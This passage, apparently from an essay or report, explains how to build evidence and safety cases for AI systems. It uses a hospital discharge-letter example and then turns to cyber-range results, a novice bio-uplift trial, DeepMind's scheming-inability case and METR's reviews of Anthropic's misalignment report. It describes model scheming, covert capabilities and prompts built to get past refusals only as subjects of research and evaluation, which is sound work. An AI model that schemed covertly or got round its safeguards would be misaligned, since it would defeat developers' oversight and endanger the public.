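The 3% matters when she builds the overall rate from separate tests of each kind, because she has no failure rate for kinds she hasn't seen. The cautious choice is to assume that every request of an unseen kind fails. If the familiar kinds together fail 0.38% of the time, the overall rate is then at most about 3.4%. That would meet the ministry's goal that 95% of requests get an answer nobody has to redo, but not a limit like the hospital's.

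Böhme also estimates how many kinds are still missing, using a formula from ecology, f₁² / (2f₂), where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. (The formula omits a correction that hardly matters in large samples.) If 100 kinds of request appeared exactly twice, about 450 haven't appeared. Each would make up roughly 1 in 15,000 requests on average, so the ministry can't realistically find and test them all in advance.

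All of these figures depend on how the assessor divides requests into kinds, and kinds that are too broad or too narrow give estimates that would not help the ministry. The first version of OpenAI's dataset sampled 100,000 messages a month and sorted them into seven broad topics. With categories that broad, no kind is likely to appear just once, so the estimate would be zero. If only requests with identical wording counted as the same kind, almost every request would be unique, and the estimate would be close to 100%.

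Fuzzing has a more natural unit to count because software can record which path an input takes, though Böhme's fuzzer also grouped similar paths together. For a chatbot, it seems best to put two requests in the same kind only if success on one is a good reason to expect success on the other. The assessor should write down her rules for sorting requests before she counts, and have a second person sort some of the same requests. She can't get the number of kinds seen only once from OpenAI's published data, because OpenAI groups rare work activities under "Other", partly to protect privacy.

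Böhme notes that the estimates hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. Similarly, if the ministry's 10,000 requests come from fifty volunteers who like new technology, the 3% applies to them and may be wrong for the rest of the staff.

### How to tell when the assumptions fail

These calculations assume that the tests are independent. If 3,000 requests without a failure came from 30 people who each sent 100 nearly identical ones, they might provide little more evidence than 30 tests, which would show only that the failure rate is below about 10%. The tests probably aren't independent if failures cluster on one ward, on one day or with one user. Long conversations also distort the Good-Turing estimate. If someone sends five messages about a new subject, that kind of request is recorded five times and isn't counted among the kinds seen only once, so the estimate comes out too low. The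 assessor can avoid this by counting conversations instead of messages.

A related problem arises if the hospital tunes the system on the drafts it uses for the test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* points out that some dependence of this sort doesn't always invalidate a conclusion about new cases, but it may make the margin of error much wider, so the hospital would need a larger sample.

The profile also has to stay stable. To check this, the assessor can split her sample by date and compare the shares in each part. She can also use the first 5,000 requests to predict what share of the next few hundred will be of new kinds. If she expects 4% and finds 10%, the staff are probably using the chatbot differently, or she has started sorting requests more finely. The ministry will need to keep checking this after release.

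Finally, the people who judge the results have to be reliable. If the hospital's doctors overlook one serious error in five, it needs about 3,744 apparently clean drafts instead of 2,995 to support the same claim. If they overlook half, it needs about 6,000. Doctors can also report errors that aren't there, which can make a good system fail. If they wrongly reported a serious error in 1 in 500 good drafts, they would report about six in the sample, even if the system had made none. A second doctor can recheck the few drafts the first marked as wrong. Overlooked errors are harder to deal with because the drafts containing them pass as clean, but the hospital can use the planted errors to estimate how many its doctors miss.

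## Claims that a system cannot be used to cause serious harm

The hospital's 2,995 clean drafts are evidence about how the system behaves when people use it roughly as the purpose statement describes. Suppose someone steals a ward doctor's login and asks the system for help breaking into the hospital's payroll. The statement covers only discharge summaries, but the thief has no reason to follow it, and the clean drafts are no evidence about how the system will respond.

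An operational profile doesn't help much either, because an attacker doesn't pick requests at random. If an assessor tests 3,000 ordinary requests to the ministry's chatbot and none gets dangerous help, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests of that sort would. But if one wording in a million gets dangerous help, an attacker will look for that wording, and once he finds it he can use it every day and share it.

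### One context or every context

To claim that a system is adequate for a purpose P, an evaluator names one context of use C. To make an inability claim about a harmful goal H, she has to cover every context that an attacker could bring about:

- Adequacy: in the stated context C, the probability of achieving P is high.
- Inability: in every reachable context, the probability of achieving H is below some limit s.

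An inability claim is false if the probability of H is s or more in even one reachable context. Anyone making such a claim therefore denies that the system is adequate in something close to Parker's weak sense, which requires only that someone could use the tool in some way that at least sometimes works. Parker wasn't writing about misuse, so this link is an inference from her definitions. The match is also inexact, because the weak notion covers any possible user, whereas an assessor may exclude some, such as a state weapons laboratory that wouldn't need a chatbot's help.

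The limit s also has to be far lower than buyers are used to. A tool that works once in a thousand attempts is useless to a buyer, but if 1,000 people each make one independent attempt to cause a disaster with it, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

One good discharge letter shows very little about whether the next will be good, but one successful attack refutes the claim that nobody can succeed. A failed attack shows much only if it would probably have succeeded had success been possible. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a way to misuse a model exists. If her testers would find an existing way 90% of the time, their failure to find one lowers that probability to about 9%. If they would find it only 10% of the time, their failure lowers the probability to about 47%.

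Testers can get some idea of how good they are at finding hidden abilities in the same way that the hospital checks its doctors with planted errors. A colleague hides an ability in a model, and the testers try to bring it out without knowing what it is. If they usually fail, then their failure to find a harmful ability in another model is little evidence that the model lacks it.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise safety cases for advanced AI that rest on a developer's failure to find problems at the time of release. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because test planes didn't crash. An AI developer can do something similar by removing dangerous material from the training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), this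 seems to work better against complex harms, such as help with developing weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. However, it's hard to be sure that all the dangerous material has been removed, so the developer still needs to test the system with strong attempts at misuse.

### A network that one model couldn't enter and two others could

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave an example of how such claims fail. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest simulated company network to date. In earlier networks, the institute had planted a weak route for models to find, but this one had none. Without human help, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of their target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

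Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports counts of 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute had spent five months building the network and expected it to remain difficult for much longer.

The conditions matter for what one can conclude:

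- The institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions.
- The network had automated protection, but nobody was watching it and responding.
- It was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud services and no real users.
- A setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended.

The result refutes the claim that these models, without their safeguards, cannot break into a network like this one from that starting point, but it doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released product to break into a real company.

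Generous conditions are useful for testing a claim that a model cannot do something, because a model that fails with its safeguards off and a head start would probably also fail without those advantages. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is therefore better evidence than a failure by the public version would have been. Even so, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports the institute's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different prompts. This is plausible, since Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3's public games nearly tripled when OpenAI's engineers changed two settings.

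An inability claim can therefore become false without any change to the model. The institute calls its results for the Astra models "a floor, not a ceiling". *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that better software around the models, bigger budgets or a person guiding them could improve the results. It also notes that the institute didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

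Astra's success doesn't refute a claim about Sol, but attackers can move to a new model as soon as they can get it, so a claim about the old one soon stops protecting anyone. The AI Security Institute reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an earlier and much weaker network, in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes how the institute revised its estimate of the time it takes for the length of cybersecurity tasks models can do to double, from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. At the faster rate, the tasks become nearly six times as long in a year. The hospital's purpose statement is valid for up to a year, but a claim that no available model can carry out some attack would need checking with every major release.

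Some claims still hold when a new model is released. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test by the security company Irregular, the success rate on "Hard" challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. An assessor could report that Astra failed the Elite challenges with Irregular's tools and budget. But given the institute's result, she would be unwise to claim more generally that Astra can't attack well-defended targets.

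Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", its top cyber threshold, which includes being able to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. A developer that cannot make an inability claim has to rely on safeguards. OpenAI reported that, in tests with prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

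That is a large improvement, but the claim that nobody can get past the safeguards is also an inability claim, so it is just as hard to establish. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and someone who keeps trying gives the company more chances to notice. OpenAI watches accounts it considers high-risk more closely and refuses them a wider range of requests. A refusal rate measured one request at a time doesn't account for that protection or for the attacker's persistence.

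### Whether AI helps novices in a laboratory

A harmful goal may also require physical skill, which simulated networks don't test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

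The study's main measure was completion of a core sequence of three tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) achieved. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

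Computer-based tests had suggested a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology benchmarks from about 5% to over 17%. Those novices only had to produce answers, whereas the people in the laboratory also had to handle materials and notice when something was going wrong. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it's easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone. Hong and colleagues also suggest that novices can't easily recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question, which resembles what happened to the people who asked chatbots about their symptoms.

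The trial is good evidence against reading a benchmark score as a measure of danger, but much weaker evidence that a system cannot be used to cause serious harm. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people finished the core sequence, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models date from mid-2025. The participants were mostly undergraduates with four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never showed a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

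Using an average here also has a more general problem. A hospital deciding whether a tool is adequate should look at how its typical doctor does with it, but someone judging a potential weapon has to consider the few most capable and persistent users. A trial of 77 ordinary volunteers may not include anyone like them.

Five people in the control group completed the core sequence without AI, so it would make little sense to claim that nobody with a chatbot could do so. The useful claim is that access to the model doesn't make the harm much more likely than it would be with the internet and other existing tools. This is easier to defend, but the assessor also has to measure the baseline and update it, because if older models count as existing tools, each new model may add only a little risk while the total keeps growing.

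### Whether safety belongs to the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that most of this effort is misdirected. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that, with few exceptions, asking whether a model is safe makes sense only if a context is specified. Their best example is phishing. The text of an email urging someone to open an attachment is ordinary, and the email is malicious only because of the attachment, which the model has no access to. To be sure of not helping with phishing, the model would have to refuse to write emails.

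Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where attacks arrive, for instance in email scanners. They argue that any model can be misused, so testers should measure the added risk compared with existing tools, and use attempts at misuse as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. But they accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, so models should refuse to produce it.

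Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a developer that builds the strongest possible attack with its own model may have to admit that it is releasing something dangerous, so it may prefer not to find out. A developer that wants to report an inability has a reason to test badly, since a weak attempt is likely to fail. They therefore want outside groups to lead such tests, as the AI Security Institute did with Zero Energy.

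Developers and public institutes reply that some hazards must be addressed before anyone knows the context in which a model will be used. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) can't take them back. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added stronger safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. The EU's extra duties for the most capable models rest on a similar concern and apply whatever the models are for. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues more modestly that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or deployment.

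The phishing argument seems right, and it would apply to a much more capable model too. It's less convincing for biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the hard part is the laboratory work, not the information, which fits the trial's results for mid-2025 models. But their argument depends on how much models help, so it could become false as models improve. A company can also install a better email filter in a few weeks, and there is no comparable defence against a new pathogen. Where downstream defences are weak or slow and the harm would be enormous, it is reasonable to judge the model before release, even though the judgement will be uncertain.

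The two sides disagree less about cyberattacks than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted early warning of models that could automate a complicated attack from start to finish, and the Zero Energy test provides a very similar warning. They still disagree about whether such a warning should be used mainly to delay or restrict the model, or mainly to prompt other people to strengthen their networks.

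### Which hazards a purpose can limit

A stated purpose limits a hazard when the harm comes from people trying to use the system properly, because tests of their uses show how often it happens, or when somebody enforces the purpose. For example, a thief with a stolen login can ignore a rule that says "discharge summaries only", but can't do most of the same harm if the software has no free-text box and opens only one patient's notes at a time.

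| Hazard | Can a stated purpose limit it? | What the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong dose in a draft | Yes | Tests on the uses that the statement covers |
| Staff use the system for children, whom the statement excludes | Only if the software blocks it | A check that the block works |
| A thief uses a stolen login to read patients' records | Only as far as access controls enforce it | Attempts by skilled testers to get past the controls |
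| A fraudster writes phishing emails with a public chatbot | No | Defences where the emails arrive |
| Someone seeks a model's help to make a biological weapon | No | Strong tests of the model and its safeguards before release, and a comparison with existing tools |

The hospital can deal with the hazards in the first three rows itself, but it can do little about the last two. Even if it locks down its own software completely, the same model may be available to anyone through a public chatbot. Only the developer, or a government with access to the model, can test for those hazards before release.

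## Resting a safety case on a stated purpose

The hospital has a purpose statement, 2,995 clean drafts and a rule that a doctor checks every letter. Someone still has to explain why these make the system safe enough to use on patients. A safety case is that explanation in writing, laid out so that a reader who disagrees can point to the step that fails. According to Feakins and colleagues, the UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and they have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

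### How a safety case fits together

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "doctors catch at least three in four serious errors". Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts. The argument connects the evidence to the claim, and in this example it has to explain why doctors who catch planted errors in a test would also catch real ones on a ward.

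The author starts with a top claim and the context in which it should hold, then lists the hazards, or potential sources of harm. For each hazard, the author writes sub-claims and keeps splitting them until there is evidence for each one. If all the sub-claims are true, the top claim should be true too.

A defeater is a reason that would undo one of these steps. It may show that a claim is false, or that the evidence does not support the claim, which may still be true. For example, if the doctors in the test knew that every draft contained an error, a perfect score would be weak evidence of how carefully they read drafts in routine work.

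It's easy for a safety case to leave out the argument that connects its evidence to its claim. Feakins and colleagues found a published framework for AI that goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. A reader can check such evidence and still not know why it would rule out an attack that nobody tried.

### A case for the discharge summaries

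Before writing a top claim, the hospital has to decide how much harm is acceptable. Its purpose statement limits serious errors in drafts but not in the signed letters that patients receive. Suppose an audit of letters doctors wrote without the system finds that 10 in 20,000 contained a serious error that wasn't in the notes. The hospital decides to allow at most half as many, or 5 in 20,000. It also decides that doctors mustn't become worse at noticing mistakes in the notes.

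Lee and colleagues point out that people often judge AI against an existing system that nobody formally certified. The audit therefore needs as much care as the tests. If the audit missed errors, the hospital's limit is stricter than intended, and if it counted errors that weren't there, the limit is too loose.

| Step | Claim | Evidence | Fields it depends on | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
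| Top claim | Drafting letters with this system exposes patients to no unacceptable risk of serious harm | The four sub-claims below | Task, exact system, circumstances, period of validity, consequences of error | A hazard that nobody listed |
| Errors in drafts | At most 1 draft in 1,000 contains a serious error | 2,995 clean drafts from past stays | Success, minimum acceptable rate, exact system, circumstances | Staff had tuned the instructions on the same drafts |
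| Errors that reach patients | Doctors catch at least three in four of these errors before signing | Doctors catch 83 of 100 planted errors | Users, who checks the output | Real errors are harder to spot |
| Mistakes already in the notes | Doctors notice these at least as often as when they wrote the letters themselves | A trial with altered copies of notes, with and without the system | Success, users, who checks the output | Doctors had more time in the trial than on the wards |
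| Excluded patients | The software won't draft letters for them | Staff try it on test records for children and maternity patients | Excluded uses | Some real records lack a date of birth |

The limit on drafts allows up to 20 a year to contain serious errors. If doctors catch three in four of these drafts, 5 get through. To show with 95% confidence that doctors catch at least three in four, the test requires them to catch at least 83 of the 100 planted errors.

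Combining these two results doesn't lower the confidence. If, in the long run, more than 5 letters in 20,000 went out with a serious error, at least one of the two claims would be false, and a false claim had at most a 5% chance of passing its test.

This calculation assumes that doctors catch planted and real errors equally often. But doctors in a test expect errors, whereas serious ones are very rare on the wards. To find out how much this matters, the hospital could plant a few errors in live drafts without warning, as long as a second doctor stops any letter that still contains one.

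Listing the fields also shows which steps need new evidence after a change. If nurses took over the checking, the result on planted errors would no longer support the case, but the 2,995 clean drafts still would. The claim that the list of hazards is complete is harder to support, because no test can prove it. The hospital can ask people who see different problems, such as a pharmacist and a night nurse, what else could go wrong.

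### Doing the job well and doing no unacceptable harm

The hospital wants to know whether the system does its job and whether it avoids unacceptable harm. These are separate claims because a system can do either without the other. A system that answers every request with "I can't draft this letter" puts no wrong doses in letters, but it's useless. A system whose drafts are accurate but take doctors 25 minutes to check is also useless.

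A system can also meet the purpose statement while making patients less safe. Suppose a nurse enters ten times the right dose of a blood thinner in the notes. Under the hospital's rules, a draft that repeats this dose counts as a success. A doctor writing the letter herself might have noticed the error, but if she only compares the draft with the notes, she sees that they match and signs. If this happened often enough, more patients would get wrong doses than before the hospital adopted the system.

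The hospital could write every such limit into the purpose, as Parker allows, but it would then have to find all the hazards while writing the purpose statement. The people who know what a good letter looks like may not know how the software handles patients' records. A single verdict of "adequate" would also not show which requirement was hardest to meet, and the requirements can conflict. For example, shorter drafts would help doctors finish within ten minutes but might leave out details that would alert them to an error.

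Safety engineers in the UK also often do more than meet a fixed limit. Feakins and colleagues describe the principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that whoever is responsible for the risk should keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Under this principle, even if the system meets the limit by letting only 4 letters in 20,000 through, the hospital should still have ordinary software copy doses from the prescription record if it can do so cheaply.

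### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that a model's developers didn't intend. The company argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm in this way. The top claim was that the model could not cause severe harm in a certain deployment even if it was misaligned, meaning that it had such aims. The argument had two premises:

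1. To cause severe harm there, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. The model lacked at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the top claim follows. The company supported the first with published research and its own analysis of threats, and the second with tests on tasks that stood in for the real ones. It therefore did not have to prove that the model's aims were good, which would have been harder.

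Barrett and colleagues (2026) reviewed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total, with little contact with the company. They praised the case as unusually open about its structure and some of its weaknesses, but they could not tell exactly what it covered. Many of their doubts arose on their first reading.

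The case didn't define "severe harm". Elsewhere, DeepMind had described it as harm to humanity on a significant scale and left society to decide which harms qualify. Barrett and colleagues had to choose their own threshold, which was a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

The threshold affects which events count against the argument. DeepMind supported its first premise by claiming that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers replied with two accidents, only the first of which meets their own threshold. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost over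 $460 million.

One such case is enough to refute DeepMind's claim as worded. It wouldn't refute the narrower claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm *deliberately*, since nobody at CrowdStrike meant to crash anything. Accidents count against DeepMind's top claim because it covered all severe harm, but they wouldn't count against a claim limited to scheming, which was the subject of most of DeepMind's text.

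It was also unclear what the system included. "The model" could mean the trained model alone, or the model with its memory, tools and filters. A test of one gives only limited evidence about the other.

DeepMind described the setting as "internal deployment", but that could mean use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The case didn't specify which teams would use the model, what they would use it for or how anyone would supervise them. A bad suggestion in a research notebook might waste an afternoon, but in an Android update it could affect billions of phones.

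The case also had no firm period of validity. The company informally limited it to "immediate successors" within four months but did not tie this limit to anything measurable. Barrett and colleagues noted that developers want their models to plan well and understand people, and that these abilities contribute to the ones the case assumed were missing. The company was therefore working towards the conditions under which its case would fail, so it needed to specify which observations would invalidate it.

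These gaps correspond closely to fields in the hospital's purpose statement: the consequences of error, the exact system, the users and circumstances, and the period of validity. To give an invented example, the completed fields might have described 200 engineers using a named version of Gemini, with listed tools and filters, to draft code that colleagues reviewed. The claim might then have been that this use would not cause an incident above the reviewers' threshold before 1 September. This claim is much narrower, but an outsider could examine it.

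An inability claim normally has to hold in every context that anyone could create, which may explain why nobody specified a context. But DeepMind's argument relied on human oversight, and some reviewers wondered on first reading whether it was an inability argument. If the conclusion depends on how people supervise the model, the author has to describe that supervision.

Filling in the fields would not have strengthened the evidence. The reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the claim that the model didn't reliably succeed at DeepMind's particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in deployment.

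This criticism holds the safety case to the standard for a deployment decision, but it was unclear whether the case had supported such a decision or was exploratory research. An unspecified deployment is much easier to excuse in a research paper because readers can treat the argument as a template. Barrett and colleagues attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to this company alone. A board that wanted to rely on the case would still need the missing details.

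### Arguing from tests at release

One of the reviewers' objections was that product tests can't justify deploying a system that could do severe harm unless there is also evidence about the organisation and how it works. Feakins and colleagues similarly complain that safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general purpose models) rely on tests at release. In engineering, a safety case runs from the start of development until the system leaves service. But one influential AI framework, by Clymer and colleagues, applies to a "deployment window", and other work proposes a separate case for a model's initial training. Separating the stages makes it harder to see how decisions at one affect the next.

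An engineer first tries to remove a hazard. If that isn't possible, she tries to make the harm less likely or less severe, then records the remaining risk and who has accepted it. In their sample argument, Feakins and colleagues give each of two hazards its own controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. One of the hazards is help with weapons of mass destruction.

The hospital's case looks weak by this standard. Copying doses with ordinary software would remove one source of error before any testing, and the medical director could formally accept the remaining risk. The hospital should also plan for the end of the system's life. Counting error-free draft summaries can't reveal whether doctors have come to depend on the system. If the supplier goes bankrupt after five years, some doctors may never have written a discharge summary on their own.

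Feakins and colleagues add that researchers justify safety cases for AI by pointing to the record of safety cases in dangerous industries. If AI developers keep the name but drop the methods used in those industries, that record is no longer a reason to trust their safety cases.

Frontier researchers can reasonably reply that Clymer and colleagues chose to focus on deployment decisions and said their framework could be adapted to decisions about training. Somebody also has to decide whether to release a model, and a document written for that decision is useful even if it leaves out what happened before it.

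AI developers also can't argue from design as aircraft engineers can. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of a model's abilities after training it, rather than building them to a specification. Even a complete record of careful training decisions would leave much of the model's behaviour unknown, so a safety case for AI will probably always depend more on tests than one for an aircraft does.

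Practice may also be ahead of the written arguments. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers combine safeguards during training, in the finished product and in monitoring after release, so that one may stop what another misses. Anthropic's latest risk report covers the period from February to July 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

These replies explain why tests at release matter so much for AI, but they don't justify a safety case that ends with those tests. A developer that already monitors its models after release can include this in its safety case and state how it would respond to any problem it found.

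### Whether safety cases harm reasoning

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a more basic objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

Someone who has to write a case that a system is safe knows the conclusion before looking at the results. They may then treat each sub-claim as a gap to fill and each worrying result as an objection to explain away. Engineers have long called this "paper safety", where a document merely approves a decision people have already made. Feakins and colleagues respond that a proper case gathers evidence about risks throughout development. That describes how a good case should work, but it doesn't show that people under pressure will write good ones.

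If the hospital collects evidence without writing a safety case, somebody still has to decide whether 2,995 clean drafts are enough, and nobody else can find mistakes in that person's reasoning unless it is written down. It seems better to keep the document and change who works on it. Barrett and colleagues wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the system was not safe to deploy. The hospital could ask a doctor who dislikes the system to do the same before its board reads the case in favour.

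Settling the purpose statement before anyone sees the results would also stop an author from removing the surgical wards from it because the error rate there was high.

Outside review takes time that developers racing to release models may not want to give. But reviewers can review a report again after the developer revises it. METR (2026) reviewed the February version of an Anthropic report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then reviewed the revised version that Anthropic sent in March.

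### Safety that rests on limited abilities

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an argument much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment has eight main claims. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern how likely misalignment is, whether safeguards would limit the harm, and whether Anthropic has considered the right threats.

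In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm had indeed been low as of July, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

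The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but according to Jurkovic and colleagues, it made no redactions and none of their conclusions changed during its checks.

A reviewer can therefore accept a top claim while doubting much of the argument for it. That may be enough to decide about current models, but it's a poor basis for the next decision, because the argument depends partly on the models' abilities, which are what developers are trying hardest to change. Anthropic's rating of the misalignment risk rose from "very low" to "low" between its first two risk reports. METR had much greater access to the company's data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible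 that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In a safety case that rests on a purpose, the evidence that a system does its job can therefore get stronger while the evidence that it does no harm gets weaker. Suppose the hospital's supplier offers a new model that writes clearer letters and makes half as many serious errors. When the hospital repeats its tests, the claim about drafts gets stronger. But if the hospital trusted the old model partly because it couldn't do much damage, that reason is now weaker, and good test results on drafts can't replace it.

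The hospital can check its case for this by asking which steps would fail if the model became far more capable. The software opens one patient's notes and returns a text that a doctor reads, so a more capable model has few extra ways to cause harm as long as those restrictions hold. The hospital would still need to repeat the planted-error test, since doctors may read less carefully as drafts improve. But if it later let the system order blood tests and change prescriptions without approval, it would lose the protection of the doctor's check. The case would then depend much more on the model's limited abilities or on evidence that it behaves well, and METR found Anthropic's report inadequate on that point.

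## Keeping the claim true when others build on the model and use changes

The hospital tested its discharge system with one version of a model, on certain wards, with doctors who had an hour's training. The hospital didn't build the model or the software around it, and the model, the wards and the doctors' habits will all change. Engineers who sell parts to other engineers already have a way to deal with some of these problems.

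### Parts that suppliers validate before they know the product

A company that makes chips for cars may not know whether a customer will use them in the brakes or the windows. Building a chip for each function would be inefficient, as Neil Stroud of the chip designer ARM says in Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context*. So the company makes assumptions about what a typical customer will need, validates the chip under them, and publishes them. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, calls such a part a "safety element out of context".

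Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) lists what the customer gets with the part. Assumptions of use are conditions that the final system must meet, such as having a safety mechanism elsewhere in the vehicle. Assumptions of environment cover things like electrical connections and temperature limits. The supplier also provides its analysis of how the part can fail and a safety manual that explains how to integrate, configure, test and validate the part. Industrial control parts that comply with IEC 61508 also come with a safety manual.

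Suppose a chip maker claims that its chip will report any memory fault within ten milliseconds, provided a separate timer restarts the chip whenever it stops responding. A firm that uses the chip in brakes has to show that its brakes include such a timer. (One of Microchip's safety manuals requires builders to fulfil every assumption of use it lists.) If the firm can't show this, the chip maker's claim doesn't cover the brakes, and the firm has to change the design or find other evidence.

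This arrangement suits a general purpose part because the chip maker doesn't need to know about the brakes and the brake firm doesn't need to study the inside of the chip. But the claim holds only under certain conditions, and someone has to check them in every product.

### A safety manual for a language model

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI developers provide something similar, which it says they don't do at present. Each model would come with the assumptions under which the developer's safety claim holds, the known ways the model can fail or be attacked, and test results tied to an identified version.

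For the model behind the discharge letters, the assumptions of use might look like this invented list:

| Assumption of use | How the builder could show that it holds |
|---|---|
| The product uses version 4.1, with the developer's filter switched on | Configuration records, and an alert when either changes |
| Each request contains at most 60 pages of English text | A length limit in the software |
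| Text in a patient's notes can't override the model's instructions | Testers hide instructions in sample notes |
| The model can't change records or send messages | A check of its permissions |
| A qualified person checks every output before anyone acts on it | Planted errors, and logs of which notes the person opened |

The fourth assumption, about permissions, is much like one for a chip because an engineer can check it in an afternoon. The last assumption is far harder to establish. The hospital needed a test with 100 planted errors to learn how well its doctors check drafts, and it would have to repeat the test as the drafts improve. By including this assumption, a developer can pass most of the difficulty on to its customers.

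If a developer wrote only "the builder must validate the model for its own use", that would be good advice, but the builder would learn nothing about the model. A useful manual also includes a claim that saves the builder some work. For example, the developer might report that the model kept to its instructions in all but three of 5,000 test conversations, and that it tends to leave out drugs that a doctor stopped and later restarted. The hospital would then know to include many patients with restarted drugs in its own tests.

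The list of failures would still be less complete than a chip maker's, so the developer would need to update the manual after release, using reports from customers.

### A robot maker tries to reuse DeepMind's safety case

Barrett and colleagues also explored what happens when a customer has to rely on a developer's existing safety case. Their example is RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots share a workspace with people in places such as car factories and biology labs. Its chief executive wants to make software development faster and cheaper with a coding agent that runs on Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp already has an adequate safety case for code written by people, so its safety team only has to consider the new risks from an agent, particularly scheming and mistakes.

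Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy worked on the scenario for twelve weeks. They played the experts who write the case and the managers who rely on it. They first considered allowing general use of the agent throughout the company, using Google DeepMind's case about scheming as the component case.

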